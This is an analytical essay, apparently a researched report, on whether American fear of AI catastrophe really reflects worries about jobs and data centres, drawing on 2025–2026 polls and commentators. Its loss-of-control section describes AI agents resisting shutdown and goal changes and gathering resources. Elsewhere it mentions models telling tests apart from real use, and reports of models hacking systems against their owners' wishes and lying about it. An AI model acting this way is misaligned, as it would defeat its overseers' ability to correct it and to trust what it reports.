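# Is public fear of AI catastrophe really about jobs and data centres? The arguments and the evidence

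## What the public fears about AI, and what there is to explain

Pollsters have been asking Americans since 2023 whether artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out the human race, and a large share say it might. In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a poll YouGov runs for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity. But the politics of AI in the United States has mostly been about other things. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) listed data centre construction among the most potent AI issues in that year's midterm elections. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from September 2026, described a backlash that had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

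Many commentators conclude from these two facts that people who tell pollsters AI may kill everyone are really worried about their pay, or angry about a data centre being built nearby. Others think people fear a catastrophe because they have heard arguments and warnings that one could happen, or because they distrust the companies and officials in charge. It is hard to judge between these explanations when "the public fears AI" can mean several different things.

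### How AI could escape human control

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Most versions of the worry involve loss of control, in which AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control similarly, adding that there is "no clear path to regaining control".

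The argument starts from how developers build AI models, which is by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output scores well, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what a model will aim at in a situation the training did not cover, so it may end up pursuing something its developers did not intend. Specialists call this misalignment. It matters little in a chatbot that answers a question and stops, but more in an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself with access to computers and money.

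An AI agent whose task is to earn trading profits will earn nothing after somebody switches it off, and less if somebody rewrites its task, so plans that keep it running and unaltered score better. Almost any long-term goal similarly gives a capable planner a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, and the planner needs neither malice nor consciousness for this. If such systems become better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, the people who notice the problem may be unable to do anything about it.

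Regulators have taken up this reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals among the sources of the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds two routes that don't require an AI to disobey. People could deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI could gradually gain so much economic, cultural and governmental influence that nobody can take it back.

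Sceptics can reject the argument at any step, by doubting that goals will stray far, that systems will become capable enough, or that people would be slow to notice. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. The report predates the models of late 2026.

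### What a data centre takes from its neighbours

A data centre is a building, often the size of a warehouse or larger, full of computers that store data and run online services. Many of the newest ones train and run AI models. The United States has more than 4,000, according to Pew Research Center (2026), with especially large numbers in Virginia, Texas and California.

The computers use power around the clock and turn it into heat, and many centres use water to carry the heat away. TechRadar cites an estimate of 5 million gallons a day for a large centre, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people uses. Across a whole state the amounts look small. CBS News gives a high estimate for Texas of about 2.7% of the state's yearly water use in 2030. But the demand is concentrated where developers build, and in Texas these places are mostly rural, with cheap land, big power lines nearby and few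 zoning rules. AllSides explains that when data centres push up demand for power faster than utilities can add supply, wholesale prices rise and ordinary customers pay part of the difference. States still offer incentives to attract the centres because they can bring communities construction jobs and tax revenue.

Americans' views of data centres match these pros and cons fairly closely. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* found that 39% called data centres mostly bad for the environment and 38% mostly bad for home energy costs, while on local jobs more people called them mostly good (25%) than mostly bad (15%). The Star reported a March 2026 poll in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone could hold all these objections and still think AI itself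 is harmless. So the size of the opposition is not enough to support the data-centre explanation, which claims that hostility to AI, including fear of catastrophe, mostly grows out of local opposition to data centres.

### Belief, dislike and action

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that people's beliefs about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into action. For AI, that gives three things to explain: the belief that a catastrophe is possible, a general dislike of the technology, and political action against it.

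The evidence is firmest on general dislike of AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data, including only those with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of taking whoever signs up. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the survey offers. The Pew survey allows a middle answer, which 37% chose; 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. The Ipsos survey described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good, a ratio of about four to three. The trend towards negative views is less ambiguous, since the ratio in Pew's question was only about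 two to one in 2021.

Belief in a catastrophe is harder to measure. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov asked respondents how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". On the destruction of humanity, 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. More respondents, 63%, thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it.

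These numbers are less reliable than they look. The published results for the question contain no "not sure" answer, so even people who had never thought about it were counted on one side or the other. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI will *never* surpass human intelligence. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both predictions likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel. Roser left out polls of this kind because in one of them 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked the same question of a random panel.

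Other polls confirm that the belief is widespread but differ on how strong it is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though people can be very concerned about a risk they think is small. In the October survey for ABC News, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, half the Yahoo/YouGov figure for a similar question. Together, these polls suggest that most Americans take the possibility seriously and that between a quarter and a half would call it likely. Nearly all of these data are American and from 2025 and 2026, and Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI.

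In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults the same year, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, though at least four other possible causes worried more people. Since then, concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts it at 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. A Politico poll taken the following week found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). That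 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

People turn out against data centres and hardly at all against extinction from AI, but this is weak evidence that they don't fear extinction. The largest AI safety protest up to February 2026, by the organisers' description, drew about 300 people in London, as SmarterArticles recounts. Someone can believe for forty years that a nuclear war is possible and never attend a march, yet go to a zoning meeting because it is local, has a set date, and the council might listen. Many people also evidently use a technology while expecting the worst from it. In the Yahoo/YouGov sample, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful.

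### Fear for oneself and fear for everyone

People can worry about AI's effect on themselves (self-interested concern) or on the country and people in general (what political scientists call sociotropic concern). In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, more Americans expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity (47%) than on their own life (32%).

The same split is sharper in views about work. In March 2026, 70% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Yet only 30% of employed people feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, according to TechSpot. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more broadly about losing one's job or having one's hours cut, the figure was 41%.

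The jobs explanation holds that fear of AI catastrophe mostly expresses or grows out of fear of losing work, income or bargaining power. About six in ten American adults have a job, so workers who fear for their own make up something like a fifth to a quarter of all adults. Even if all of them expected AI to destroy humanity, they would be a minority of the people who say that is likely. Worry about the labour market as a whole is common enough that it could explain the fear of catastrophe. But that worry is already about what AI will do to other people, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear of catastrophe as concern about one's own finances.

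### The public and the specialists

The claim that fear of AI catastrophe is really about jobs and data centres is a claim about the public, and it does little to explain the fears of people who build AI. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who mostly uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who works with it all day. Staff at the big laboratories also see models weeks before anyone outside does. Worry about electricity bills does not explain why the head of alignment science at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills humanity in the next decade above 10%, whether or not he is right.

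Taken at face value, the public is even gloomier than he is, because a majority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll chose "likely", while he puts the chance at somewhat over one in ten. The poll question had no deadline, which explains some of the difference. A bigger reason is probably that people who choose "somewhat likely" don't mean a probability above one half.

The two groups also don't necessarily fear the same event. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most Americans still worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* But the loss-of-control argument is only part of what concerns the roughly half of the public who worry more about human misuse.

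### Three strengths of the claim

People who say the fear is "really" about jobs and data centres can mean three different things, and they often switch between them.

Taken literally, the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is "really" about jobs and data centres means that there is no separate belief about catastrophe to explain. People who tell a pollster that the end of humanity is likely would be expressing dread about work, or a grievance about a local building project, because the poll gave them no other way to express it. To establish this, a researcher would have to find that answers about catastrophe rise and fall with answers about jobs and data centres as if they all measured one thing. The fear of catastrophe should also fade when the worry about work does, which is the hardest part to test. If a sizeable group of people who feel secure in their jobs and don't object to data centres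 still expected a catastrophe, the claim would be false.

A more modest version holds that jobs and data centres account for most of the hostility to AI. This version is about why people dislike AI and act against it, so it can be true even if everyone in the 53% meant what they told the pollster, as long as that belief leads few of them to act. Its defenders would have to show that worries about work, bills and water predict who dislikes AI and who votes against it better than fear of catastrophe does.

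In the mildest version, the fear comes from something else, perhaps warnings or distrust, and a threatened job or a noisy data centre nearby makes it stronger. To test this, researchers can compare people who have heard the same warnings and trust the industry equally little. Those with more to lose from AI should fear a catastrophe more, and those with nothing to lose should still fear it somewhat. It is hard to rule out a common cause, a third factor that produces both worries without either causing the other. Distrust is an obvious candidate. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and someone who thinks those leaders are reckless has reason to expect both a layoff and a disaster from them.

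## The case that the fear is about jobs and data centres

The idea that people who fear AI are really afraid of something economic is older than the data centre fights of 2026. Its best-known defender is Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose story was adapted into the film *Arrival*. He made two arguments, a little over three years apart, each explaining the fears of a different group of people.

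### Chiang on technologists and on everyone else

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, Chiang argued that the many technologists who feared superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Elon Musk had described an AI that was given the task of picking strawberries and kept redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroyed civilisation and covered the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang compared this AI to a start-up, which also pursues one goal, grows as fast as it can and tries to destroy its competitors. The AI never considers whether its plan is a good idea, and Chiang argued that companies don't either, because the market doesn't reward managers for doing so. The assumption that nobody could switch the AI off also reminded him of the technology industry, which had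 grown up with almost no regulation.

Chiang offered that only as an explanation of why technologists are afraid. He wrote that the strawberry scenario "sounds absurd to most people", and he wanted to explain why people in the industry took it seriously. He also considered whether technology companies were spreading the fear on purpose, to distract the public from how they make money. He rejected this because Mark Zuckerberg, who had as much to gain from a distraction as anyone, was relaxed about AI. He thought the fears were "probably genuine" and came from the habits of people who run companies that way.

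The Politico poll showed that by September 2026 most Americans took seriously the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Very few of them have ever run a start-up, so Chiang's essay can't explain their fear. His explanation of the technologists' fear is also a little less convincing now that people with no connection to Silicon Valley share it.

His other argument is the one that applies to the public. In March 2021, on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, Klein told him that many technologists and philosophers worried that a superintelligent AI would "kill us all", and asked what the worry reflected. Chiang replied that most fears about AI, like most fears of technology, are "best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine that the whole world was run like Denmark, with universal health care, childcare, free college and perhaps a basic income. He thought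 people would then worry much less about a new technology, because they mostly worry that corporations will use it to lay them off, which the technology itself doesn't require.

Chiang said "we" throughout, so he was making a claim about people in general. But Klein had asked about being killed, and Chiang answered about being laid off. He said "most fears" without specifying whether the fear of extinction was one of them. He may have seen no need to, because he didn't take the literal danger very seriously. Earlier in the interview, which took place 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, he had described the software of the time as simpler than an amoeba and said he expected it to reach the level of an ant, a mouse and a dog before it came close to a person. People who think the danger is that remote are more likely to look for a hidden reason for the fear than people who think the danger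 is real.

Polls can test the Denmark example, at least roughly. In Noahpinion's *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith cites polls in which Europeans are significantly less afraid of AI than Americans, as Chiang would expect. But the Koreans, Indians, Israelis and Chinese in these polls aren't terrified of AI either, and India's safety net is far thinner than America's. The polls also measure attitudes to AI in general, which could differ for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. And Chiang imagined a whole world run like Denmark, while real Danes are still affected by whatever American companies build.

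### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the 2017 essay a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and hypothetical superintelligent AIs both pursue a target relentlessly and ignore everything else that people value, but he didn't see why this should make anyone less worried about AI. He wrote that it would be odd to notice how much a fusion power plant resembles a star and conclude that nobody will ever build such a plant.

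Alexander also objected to Chiang's use of projection, the psychological idea that people attribute to something else what they don't want to see in themselves. A clever writer can find projection anywhere, which Alexander showed by proposing that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists such as Einstein suck resources away from the humanities. He had also seen the harm such explanations can do in psychiatry. For example, a patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

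Alexander's last point was that Chiang had the history wrong, because worry about AI didn't begin in Silicon Valley. He traced it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed the worry before the technology billionaires did.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commented that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, which Chiang thought was dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. This seems a fair reading of much of the essay. But if it is right, the essay is not an argument against the danger of AI, so it gives little support to people who want to dismiss the fear.

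The history of the worry doesn't show why the public finds it believable. Even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented it for purely intellectual reasons, a call centre worker could believe it twenty years later mainly because she expects to lose her job. At most, the history shows that the argument was in circulation, so people could have picked up the fear by hearing it.

However, the objection to projection applies in full here. "AI will take control away from humanity" sounds a bit like "management will replace me with a machine", but that resemblance is no evidence that people who say the first mean the second. The jobs explanation is better than Chiang's account of the technologists because researchers can test it without relying on resemblance. They can find out who is at risk of a layoff and ask whether those people are the ones who fear a catastrophe.

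### The argument step by step

None of the people who favour the jobs explanation sets it out in full, but put together their arguments come to something like this:

1. The people who build AI expect it to take jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. The New Republic compares this with the worst of the Great Depression, though Amodei now says he overstated the damage.
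2. Many people expect to be on the losing side. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans aren't convinced they will be the winners, and that they judge by the last 20 years of technology.
3. They can't opt out. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* that employers are making workers use AI, and that Google has put it into its search engine without offering a way to turn it off.
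4. These losses are close at hand and a machine takeover isn't, so most of the emotion that people feel about AI comes from the losses. A writer quoted in Freethought Blogs' *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) lists inequality, electricity bills, pirated art and tens of thousands of layoffs at companies such as Amazon and Meta, and scoffs at industry insiders who blame "doomers" for the public's anger.
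5. People express an emotion in whatever words they have, and a lot of the talk about AI is apocalyptic.
6. So people who tell a pollster that AI may destroy humanity are mostly expressing a fear of losing work, income or bargaining power.

The claims about layoffs, losers and forced use are plausible, and someone who fears extinction can accept all of them. The argument gets weaker when it moves from what people feel to what they believe. Americans may well be angrier about layoffs than about extinction, but that doesn't show that their fear of extinction is insincere. A smoker can be angrier about the price of cigarettes than about cancer and still sincerely believe that smoking causes cancer.

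Some evidence suggests that people use apocalyptic words for economic troubles. The opening summary of Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) lists "extreme labor market disruption" among AI's existential risks. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) calls the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies the "greatest existential risk facing society today". A survey that asked the public about "existential risk" without defining it would probably get many answers about money.

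These are the words of professional writers, though, who have a reason to use the strongest term available. The polls that produced the large numbers asked about the destruction of humanity or a threat to its survival, not about "existential risk". Agreeing that everyone will die would be a strange way to express worry about a layoff, especially in surveys that also ask about jobs.

Few writers openly argue that public fear of AI catastrophe is really about jobs and data centres. TechRadar put it most bluntly, in a headline telling readers to forget about AI ending humanity because "what people are really worried about is AI taking their jobs". Most of the writers cited for this view are explaining something else.

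### What the economic accounts explain

The best example is Krugman, who wrote in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (late September 2026) that the hostility "began as a form of NIMBYism" ("not in my back yard", or objecting to a building project because it is nearby) and then broadened into severe doubts about the whole technology. He argues that companies have never spent so much money to create so few jobs. Only about a third of the cost of a large AI training site goes on buildings and power. The rest goes on computers and related equipment, most of it imported. Employment in the official category that includes data centres has fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and spending on non-residential construction has hardly grown under Trump, despite the AI boom.

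All this is a good reason to dislike AI, but Krugman calls it the "more prosaic" reason and puts it after another. His first explanation is that Americans hear warnings almost every day that AI will destroy the human race or, failing that, everybody's job. He says the industry has a financial motive to exaggerate, but he thinks the warnings are partly right. He writes that "we should be afraid – very afraid", because AI models have hacked into secure systems against their owners' intentions and lied about it. Similarly, his earlier post gave five causes of the hostility, with the companies' own predictions of mass unemployment first and data centres third, and described them as reinforcing each other.

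Eric Levitz thought voters were uneasy and ambivalent about AI rather than hostile to it. In *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (Vox, December 2025), he disagreed with Democratic strategists who wanted their party to run against AI because voters were worried about jobs and electricity bills. He accepted that voters had these worries, but in one of the polls he cited, slightly more people were optimistic about AI than pessimistic. He expected the backlash to grow if overinvestment in data centres caused a financial crash, or if AI produced mass unemployment.

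In Levitz's article, the section on what might turn the public against AI is headed "The robot apocalypse could change things", but it describes higher bills, a crash and unemployment. This is a very clear example of a writer using the language of catastrophe for economic trouble. The article is still weak evidence for the jobs explanation, because Levitz was predicting how much people will dislike AI. He did not discuss whether people believe AI could kill them or why they fear extinction.

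The labour journalist Brian Merchant comes closer. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he asks why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September alarmed so many people when similar warnings in 2023 had mostly faded. Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone. He thinks that by 2026 the public knew much more about how AI companies behave, the harm AI was already doing, and the physical impact of data centres. He also thinks the heads of these companies had become harder to dismiss as eccentrics because they were so rich, and he points to the constant stream of news about AI models going rogue.

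In this account the fear of extinction comes from the warnings, and economic grievances make people readier to believe them. This is the mildest of the three versions of the claim and the most believable, partly because it doesn't require anybody to be confused about what they fear. Merchant also expects the fear of extinction, in turn, to help the movement against big technology companies.

Some writers on the left hold a different view that can look like the jobs explanation. They think talk of runaway AI is bogus and draws attention away from surveillance, energy use and bad working conditions. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, calls this view "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. Phillips disagrees with them about the risk, but whoever is right, their complaint fits badly with the jobs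 explanation, because the fear of extinction can only draw attention away from the fear for jobs if the two are different fears.

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues that an AI "job apocalypse" is just as speculative as extinction, and that both ideas come from the industry's exaggeration of what its products can do. If so, industry hype would be a common cause of both fears. Neither fear would explain the other, and reassuring people about their jobs would do little to reduce their fear of extinction.

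### Which came first, the data centre or the anxiety?

Data centres come into the argument in two ways, which are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the backlash is "about" data centres.

On one account, people come to oppose AI through opposing a local data centre. A developer applies to build near a town, residents hear about noise and electricity bills, and they start to ask what the building is for and who profits from it. Krugman's remark about NIMBYism implies this account. The American Prospect (2026) draws a similar lesson from Virginia, where the share of residents comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% to 35% in three years: "Proximity, it appears, breeds contempt." According to Semafor's *The year tech started losing*, the backlash against the largest data centres also "converted" politicians in both parties into AI sceptics.

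In the other account, people are already uneasy about AI, and a data centre is the one part of it that they can do something about. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, explains that ordinary people have little say in when and how technology firms release AI. A data centre, however, needs local permits and has to meet environmental rules, so people use permit hearings to raise worries about jobs, loss of control over technology and being left behind. Another Brookings article quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, from June 2026, calls the buildings "a physical symbol of wider AI anxiety".

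Commentators who call data centres a symbol or a stand-in are giving evidence against the data-centre explanation, though they can sound as if they support it. If people oppose data centres because they were already hostile to AI, the opposition is a result of that hostility and can't also be its cause.

This is less of a problem for the jobs explanation. Brookings lists the fear of AI taking jobs first among the concerns people bring to a data centre dispute, so someone could argue that fear for jobs produces both the opposition to data centres and the fear of catastrophe. But the fear of catastrophe could just as well be one of the concerns people bring. Scherer mentions that Yudkowsky, whose latest book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and his fear of extinction plainly does not come from worry about electricity bills.

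The figure that gets the most attention comes from a Milltown Partners poll, reported by Axios, in which only 8% of people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. This figure is not decisive. Milltown is a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. People can also pay for a data centre they have never seen, through higher electricity bills. And the 8% would show that living nearby makes no difference only if about 8% of supporters also knew of one near their home. Pew's finding that living near a data centre has little effect on people's views is better evidence, because it rests on that kind of comparison.

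The Virginia figures are inconclusive too, because they cover the whole state and can't show whether the people who changed their minds lived near data centres. Opinion of AI also worsened across the country during the same three years. The politicians in Semafor's article may simply have noticed their voters' views.

The timing suggests that concern about AI did not begin with local opposition to data centres. According to Pew's surveys, as reported by Levitz and Axios, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 50% by June 2025 and 52% in 2026. Most of the increase came before the local fights peaked. At the end of 2025, three-quarters of voters said they had heard little or nothing about new data centres in their communities. Opponents then blocked or delayed about as many projects in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Data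 centres may still have turned a vague unease into something stronger, but Pew's question is too crude to detect that change.

Both accounts could be true of different people. Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* lists mostly local or financial reasons for the opposition: noise, higher bills, tax breaks for rich companies. But it also lists predatory pricing, damage to education and mass surveillance, which are objections to what people do with AI and would apply wherever the data centres were built.

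### What each version predicts

These accounts differ on who should be most afraid of a catastrophe, when the fear should rise and what should calm it. When Amodei warns about unemployment and the end of humanity in the same month, any increase in fear afterwards fits almost every account, so it can't help us choose between them. A test should also measure fear of catastrophe itself. Andy Hall, a professor at Stanford, predicted a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI, but that could happen without anyone becoming more afraid of extinction.

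- If people fear a catastrophe because they fear for their own jobs, the most afraid should be workers whose tasks AI can already do, along with people at the start of their careers. (Job fears are the main reason under-30s have soured on AI, according to Axios.) Retired people should be among the least afraid. The fear should rise after layoffs in a person's own firm or occupation, and a secure job should calm it.
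- If Chiang is right that the fear is about capitalism, people who expect companies to treat workers badly should be the most afraid, whether or not their own jobs are at risk. Fear should rise with unemployment and inequality. Universal health care or a basic income should calm it, even if AI models stay exactly as dangerous as before.
- If hostility to AI starts with local costs, fear of catastrophe should be highest near data centres and where bills have gone up most. It should rise in a town after a developer announces a project there, and fall if the developer cancels the project or agrees to pay for the extra power.
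- If anxiety about AI comes first, people who oppose data centres should live no closer to them than anyone else does. Those who were already worried about AI should be the ones who turn against data centres later, and cancelling a project should leave their fear of AI about where it was.
- If jobs and data centres only amplify a fear that comes from warnings, as Merchant suggests, the most afraid should be people who have heard the warnings and also have a grievance. Fear should jump after a resignation like Coxon's, and jump further among people with more to lose. Economic security should reduce the fear without getting rid of it.

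## The rival explanations: warnings from insiders, and distrust of those in charge

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide public attention, although nobody else lost a job over it and nobody's electricity bill went up. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, put Coxon's resignation thread at 173 million views by 25 September, and cited polling in which AI gained more importance to the public in one week than in the year before. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, told readers who had only recently started worrying about AI and the end of the world that Coxon's letter was probably the reason.

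According to the warnings explanation, events like this one cause the fear. Marc Andreessen and Donald Trump both accept this explanation, though they think the warnings are nonsense.

### Warnings as testimony

Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether AI systems might escape human control, or whether a drug is safe. With drugs, people usually ask who would know and whether those people have a reason to lie. Coxon was a good witness by both standards. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and he gave up his job to speak out.

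Other insiders also voiced concern. According to Johnston, more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had called in July for ways to pace the development of the most advanced models, and after the resignation the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea, as did Elon Musk. Cigarette companies insisted for decades that their product was safe. When the people selling AI say instead that it might get out of control, someone who has never heard of misalignment can reasonably conclude that the warning has some merit.

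How much weight insiders' warnings deserve depends on how many other insiders disagree and what those giving the warnings gain by speaking up. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, described Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Four months at Anthropic can be consistent with the three years in the other description of his career, since he would have spent most of them at OpenAI.

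The alarm over the 2023 warnings mostly faded, which is a harder problem for this account. Perhaps the same warning is more convincing when the models are better, but that would mean people are responding to what they see of AI as well as to what insiders tell them.

### The claim that somebody manufactured the fear

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made the fullest case against the warnings in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. He argues that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He accepts that some of these technologies did real harm, but objects that a panic exaggerates a concern that may be legitimate until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

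To explain who spreads the panic, Andreessen borrows a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal liquor. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises his Baptists as the missionaries of the moral panic and his bootleggers as those who take advantage of the hysteria. In AI, the bootleggers would be companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. Andreessen also counts people who receive a salary or grants for warning about AI as bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the banking reforms after 2008. Reformers wanted them to break up the biggest banks, but he says they left those banks much larger.

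Some of the engineers who build AI say they are frightened of it. Andreessen suggests that some of them are boasting, since calling your own work dangerous implies that it is important. Others, he suggests, are motivated by money or have joined what he calls an apocalypse cult. He traces the wider public's fear to an old idea in Western culture, found in Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, that our inventions will rise up and destroy us. If he is right, the campaigners only inflamed a fear that people already had, so "manufactured" is too strong a word.

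Andreessen's suspicion of salaried safety researchers also applies to him, because his firm invests in technology companies and, as Johnston reports, funds some of the political advocacy against AI regulation. The loss-of-control argument doesn't require a living machine, so he doesn't rebut it by saying that AI is "math – code – computers" and will no more come alive than a toaster.

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Trump repeated the idea in a cruder form. On 14 September 2026 he called himself the "Hoax Buster", said it was a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world, and compared the fear to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces the same story to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested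 that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

The right thinks the alarm is a way to bring in regulation, but much of the left thinks companies use it to avoid scrutiny. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says it distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* finds it bizarre that an industry would call its product inevitable and also say it may exterminate everyone within a few years.

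Johnston made the same accusation against the other side. He collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting these attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling the movement a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, though some came from commentators with no known ties. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups also push the message that AI is dangerous. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his figures don't measure what share of scepticism about AI risk comes from the industry. Neither he nor Sacks shows what any ordinary person came to believe as a result, and organised campaigns often fail to persuade anybody.

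Under this explanation, the fear of catastrophe is not about jobs, whether or not the warnings are honest. Andreessen treats being killed by AI and losing work to it as separate fears with separate histories. The fear for jobs, he says, goes back to the mechanical loom and rests on the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. On his account, accepting his argument about jobs would give a reader no reason to stop worrying about extinction.

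Others conflate fear of AI catastrophe with fear of job losses. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* dismisses "AI doom" as a copy of climate alarm. It says the central claim of AI doom can be tested, but the claim it tests is that AI is destroying jobs. It cites labour market research, including a Yale Budget Lab finding that the effect on employment "remains largely speculative". That may be a fair answer to a politician who predicts mass unemployment, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape control.

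A jump in fear after a resignation like Coxon's would fit Andreessen's view as well as the view of people who take the warnings seriously. The two views differ on how carefully the public listens. If people weigh testimony, an engineer with something to lose should frighten them more than a paid campaigner who uses the same words, and a good rebuttal should calm them. If the fear is a contagion, it should depend mostly on how often people hear the warning and fade once news coverage stops.

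### Distrust of the people in charge

The public can believe AI companies' warnings even though few Americans trust the people who run them. Someone who doubts an industry's promises can still believe it when it admits a danger, particularly when the admission comes from an employee who has just quit.

According to the distrust explanation, which goes further, low trust is the common cause of all the worries about AI. People who think companies will cut corners and governments will allow it may expect anything from layoffs and surveillance to an AI system that nobody can stop.

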